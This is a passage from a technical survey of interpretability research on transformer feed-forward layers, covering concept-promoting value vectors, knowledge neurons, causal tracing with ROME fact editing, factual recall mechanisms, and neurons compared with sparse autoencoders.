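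The experiment also has no bearing on the most disputed claim about BERT's layers, that syntax comes before semantics. The annotators had two labels, neither for grammar, and the patterns they labeled "semantic" were mostly shared topics, not semantic roles or coreference.

### Concepts in all layers

A value can be meaningful without naming the exact next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore examined whether the words that a value promotes have something in common. Let $e_w$ be the output vector of word $w$, and $m$ the activation that multiplies value $v$. Leaving out normalization, adding $mv$ to the token's vector $x$ gives

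$$p(w \mid x + mv) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\, \exp(e_w \cdot mv)$$

so each memory multiplies a word's probability by a factor, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A score $e_w \cdot mv$ of 1.2 makes a word 3.3 times as likely relative to a word with a score of 0, and a score of −0.8 makes it less than half as likely.

Graduate students looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 160 values from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2 small, and noted any concept that at least four of the tokens shared. One list from GPT-2 includes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". This time, random vectors with the same mean and spread served as a control. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 percent of the top tokens belonged to a concept, compared with 22.7 percent for the random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 percent. Concepts turned up in every layer of both models,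 so the lower layers are more readable than the 2020 agreement test suggested.

The researchers also tested whether feed-forward sublayers veto the leading token by lowering its score. They took the ten largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 and computed the scores these gave to particular tokens. The average was 1.3 for tokens that had just taken the lead for good and 0.1 for tokens that had just lost it. A veto would have given the fallen tokens clearly negative scores, so they apparently lost because others overtook them. The evidence from the Wikipedia model is weaker, since its average scores were close to zero for both groups. In the last few layers of both models, some contributions did push the leading token down strongly.

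An intervention gives better evidence that the concepts matter. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 values by hand whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Using ten values that an automatic toxicity filter rated as harmless instead lowered the share only to 52.7 percent, so the choice of concept made a large difference.

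Interpreting values one at a time still has a basic weakness, because the model uses their sum, which is harder to interpret. Excluding function words and punctuation, only 11.8 percent of the top tokens of GPT-2's complete feed-forward outputs belonged to a concept. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that a combination of values may have a meaning that none of them has separately.

### Knowledge neurons

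Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that a few feed-forward neurons express a particular fact. They gave BERT-base sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation from 0 to its actual value $\bar{a}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a})}{\partial a}\, d\alpha = P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$$

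Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals the drop in probability from switching that neuron off. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact, which should remove neurons that respond to just one phrasing.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 feed-forward neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The small number is partly a result of the method, which adjusted a threshold until the average for each relation lay between 2 and 5. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none (0.09).

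Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The score selects neurons for exactly this effect, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Changing a fact is a harder test. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the values of the selected neurons and added eight times the embedding of a new answer. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4 percent of the facts, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded. The search covered only feed-forward neurons, so it can't show that attention holds less knowledge.

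Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, looking for neurons behind the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. The search identified the same BERT neuron for every pair with a plural determiner, and another neuron for most pairs with a singular one. Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as well as "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but can go with a singular one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than knowledge of a rule or a fact.

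They also object that the effect is small. Switching off the neurons changed probabilities but reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. The rest of the model evidently has enough information to get the answer right without them.

The grammar neurons, like the fact neurons, were in the top layers. Niu and colleagues take this to refute the view that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than semantics, but the search doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It measures how neurons affect the answer at the masked word, and neurons near the output are well placed to affect that answer, even if probes can detect the grammar many layers earlier.

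Feed-forward neurons can have more selective effects when the property is simpler. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) took a model that identifies speakers and set to zero the neurons that were active mainly for female voices. The error rate rose by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. When they did the same to the neurons for male voices, it rose by 2.2 points for women and 22.4 for men.

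### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a generative model with 48 layers, using a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
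3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The effect of an activation is the difference between the third run and the second:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Activations near the output at the last token of the prompt had large effects, as expected. More surprisingly, so did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward sublayers recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers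 copies the result to the last token of the prompt.

To test this, they tried to write a false fact into one feed-forward sublayer, with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a pattern of neuron activations $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $k_*$ be the pattern for "Space Needle" and $v_*$ an output that makes the model answer "Paris". In its simplest form, the edit is

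$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\, k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

This gives $W' k_* = v_*$, and any pattern perpendicular to $k_*$ produces the same output as before. The full method also adjusts for how activations usually vary together. The table compares this method with others on 7,500 false facts. It shows how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

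| Method | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wordings | Right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that ROME's success in the middle layers doesn't confirm that the facts are stored there, as Meng and colleagues had concluded. For 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, they compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero, and in layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8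 percent.

Part of the reason may be that editing works in almost any layer. Average success was above 96 percent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. This also weakens Meng and colleagues' argument, because an edit that succeeds in nearly any layer can't show which layer held the original fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries information about a fact is a separate question from where one can best intervene to change it, though they don't reject causal tracing.

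Niu and colleagues question whether ROME changes facts. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they edited it to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. The second example is less convincing, because the edit didn't imply that Rome had stopped being Italy's capital, and Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction. Niu and colleagues also ran causal traces on grammatical agreement and found no clear division between an early feed-forward site and a late attention site. Many of the traces for facts also lacked this division, so individual traces vary considerably around the averages.

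### How both sublayers recall one fact

Causal tracing suggests a division of labour but doesn't show what each sublayer contributes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model already completed correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", they describe three steps:

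1. In the early layers, feed-forward sublayers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector of its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the text.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector for Beats Music.

For the first step, the researchers converted the subject's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly half. When the researchers cancelled the feed-forward updates to the subject's vector in ten consecutive early layers, the share in layer 40 fell by about 88 percent. Cancelling the attention updates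 lowered it by less than 30 percent.

For the other steps, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen parts of the text, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

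Attention does most of the extraction. For 68.2 percent of the facts, the attention update to the last token ranked the right answer first in at least one layer, compared with 31.3 percent for the feed-forward update. The heads have to select the answer from many other associations rather than just copy the most prominent one, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector when they extracted it.

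Some attention heads also store facts, rather than only moving facts stored in feed-forward sublayers. In 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the output-value circuit of some head mapped the subject's name to the answer without help from a feed-forward sublayer. Geva and colleagues used the output matrix to read internal vectors, which is risky in early layers, but they made their main measurement of the feed-forward effect in layer 40 of 48, where such readings are more reliable.

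The relative importance of feed-forward and attention sublayers also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward sublayers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that in Qwen-based models the attention sublayers matter more for factual recall. Most of the evidence here comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which may not be typical. The training experiments with frozen sublayers agree with the GPT results.

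### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have stopped interpreting neurons directly, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. A related tool, the transcoder, is a network that learns to imitate a feed-forward sublayer while keeping few of its own units active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether these tools improve on the original neurons.

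The table shows results for layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The description score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity on new text from its own summary of what activates the feature. For the last column, a person examined 50 features of each kind, without knowing their origin, and counted how many stood for a concept, how many followed a superficial pattern such as a single word, and how many had no clear pattern.

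| Features | Description score | Share of output variance retained | Concept, superficial, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 100% | 8, 6, 36 |
| Ten most active neurons only | 0.772 | 16% | 9, 9, 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 70% | 9, 6, 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 64% | 11, 16, 23 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 100% | not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders have only a small advantage over the neurons. The neurons did slightly worse on descriptions but better on a redundancy test, which measures whether a simple concept is split over several features. However, the untrained model's description score is only 0.031 below that of the trained neurons. The description test therefore barely separates features produced by training from random ones, and similar scores on it are weak evidence of similar quality.

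Both methods did worse in the human ratings than the title suggests. The annotator, who was one of the researchers, found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, whereas the annotators in 2020 found a pattern for every key. The two studies used different models and different standards, and in 2020 a pattern needed to cover only three of 25 prefixes. Keeping just the ten most active neurons made the descriptions more accurate but lost 84 percent of the variance in the output. As in the 2020 experiments, most of the sublayer's output comes from many memories combined.

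Methods with similar scores can also find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the sublayer's 9,216 values with those of the transcoder's 16,384 features. Only 527 pairs matched closely, and 66 percent of the transcoder's features had no near counterpart among the values. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't use.
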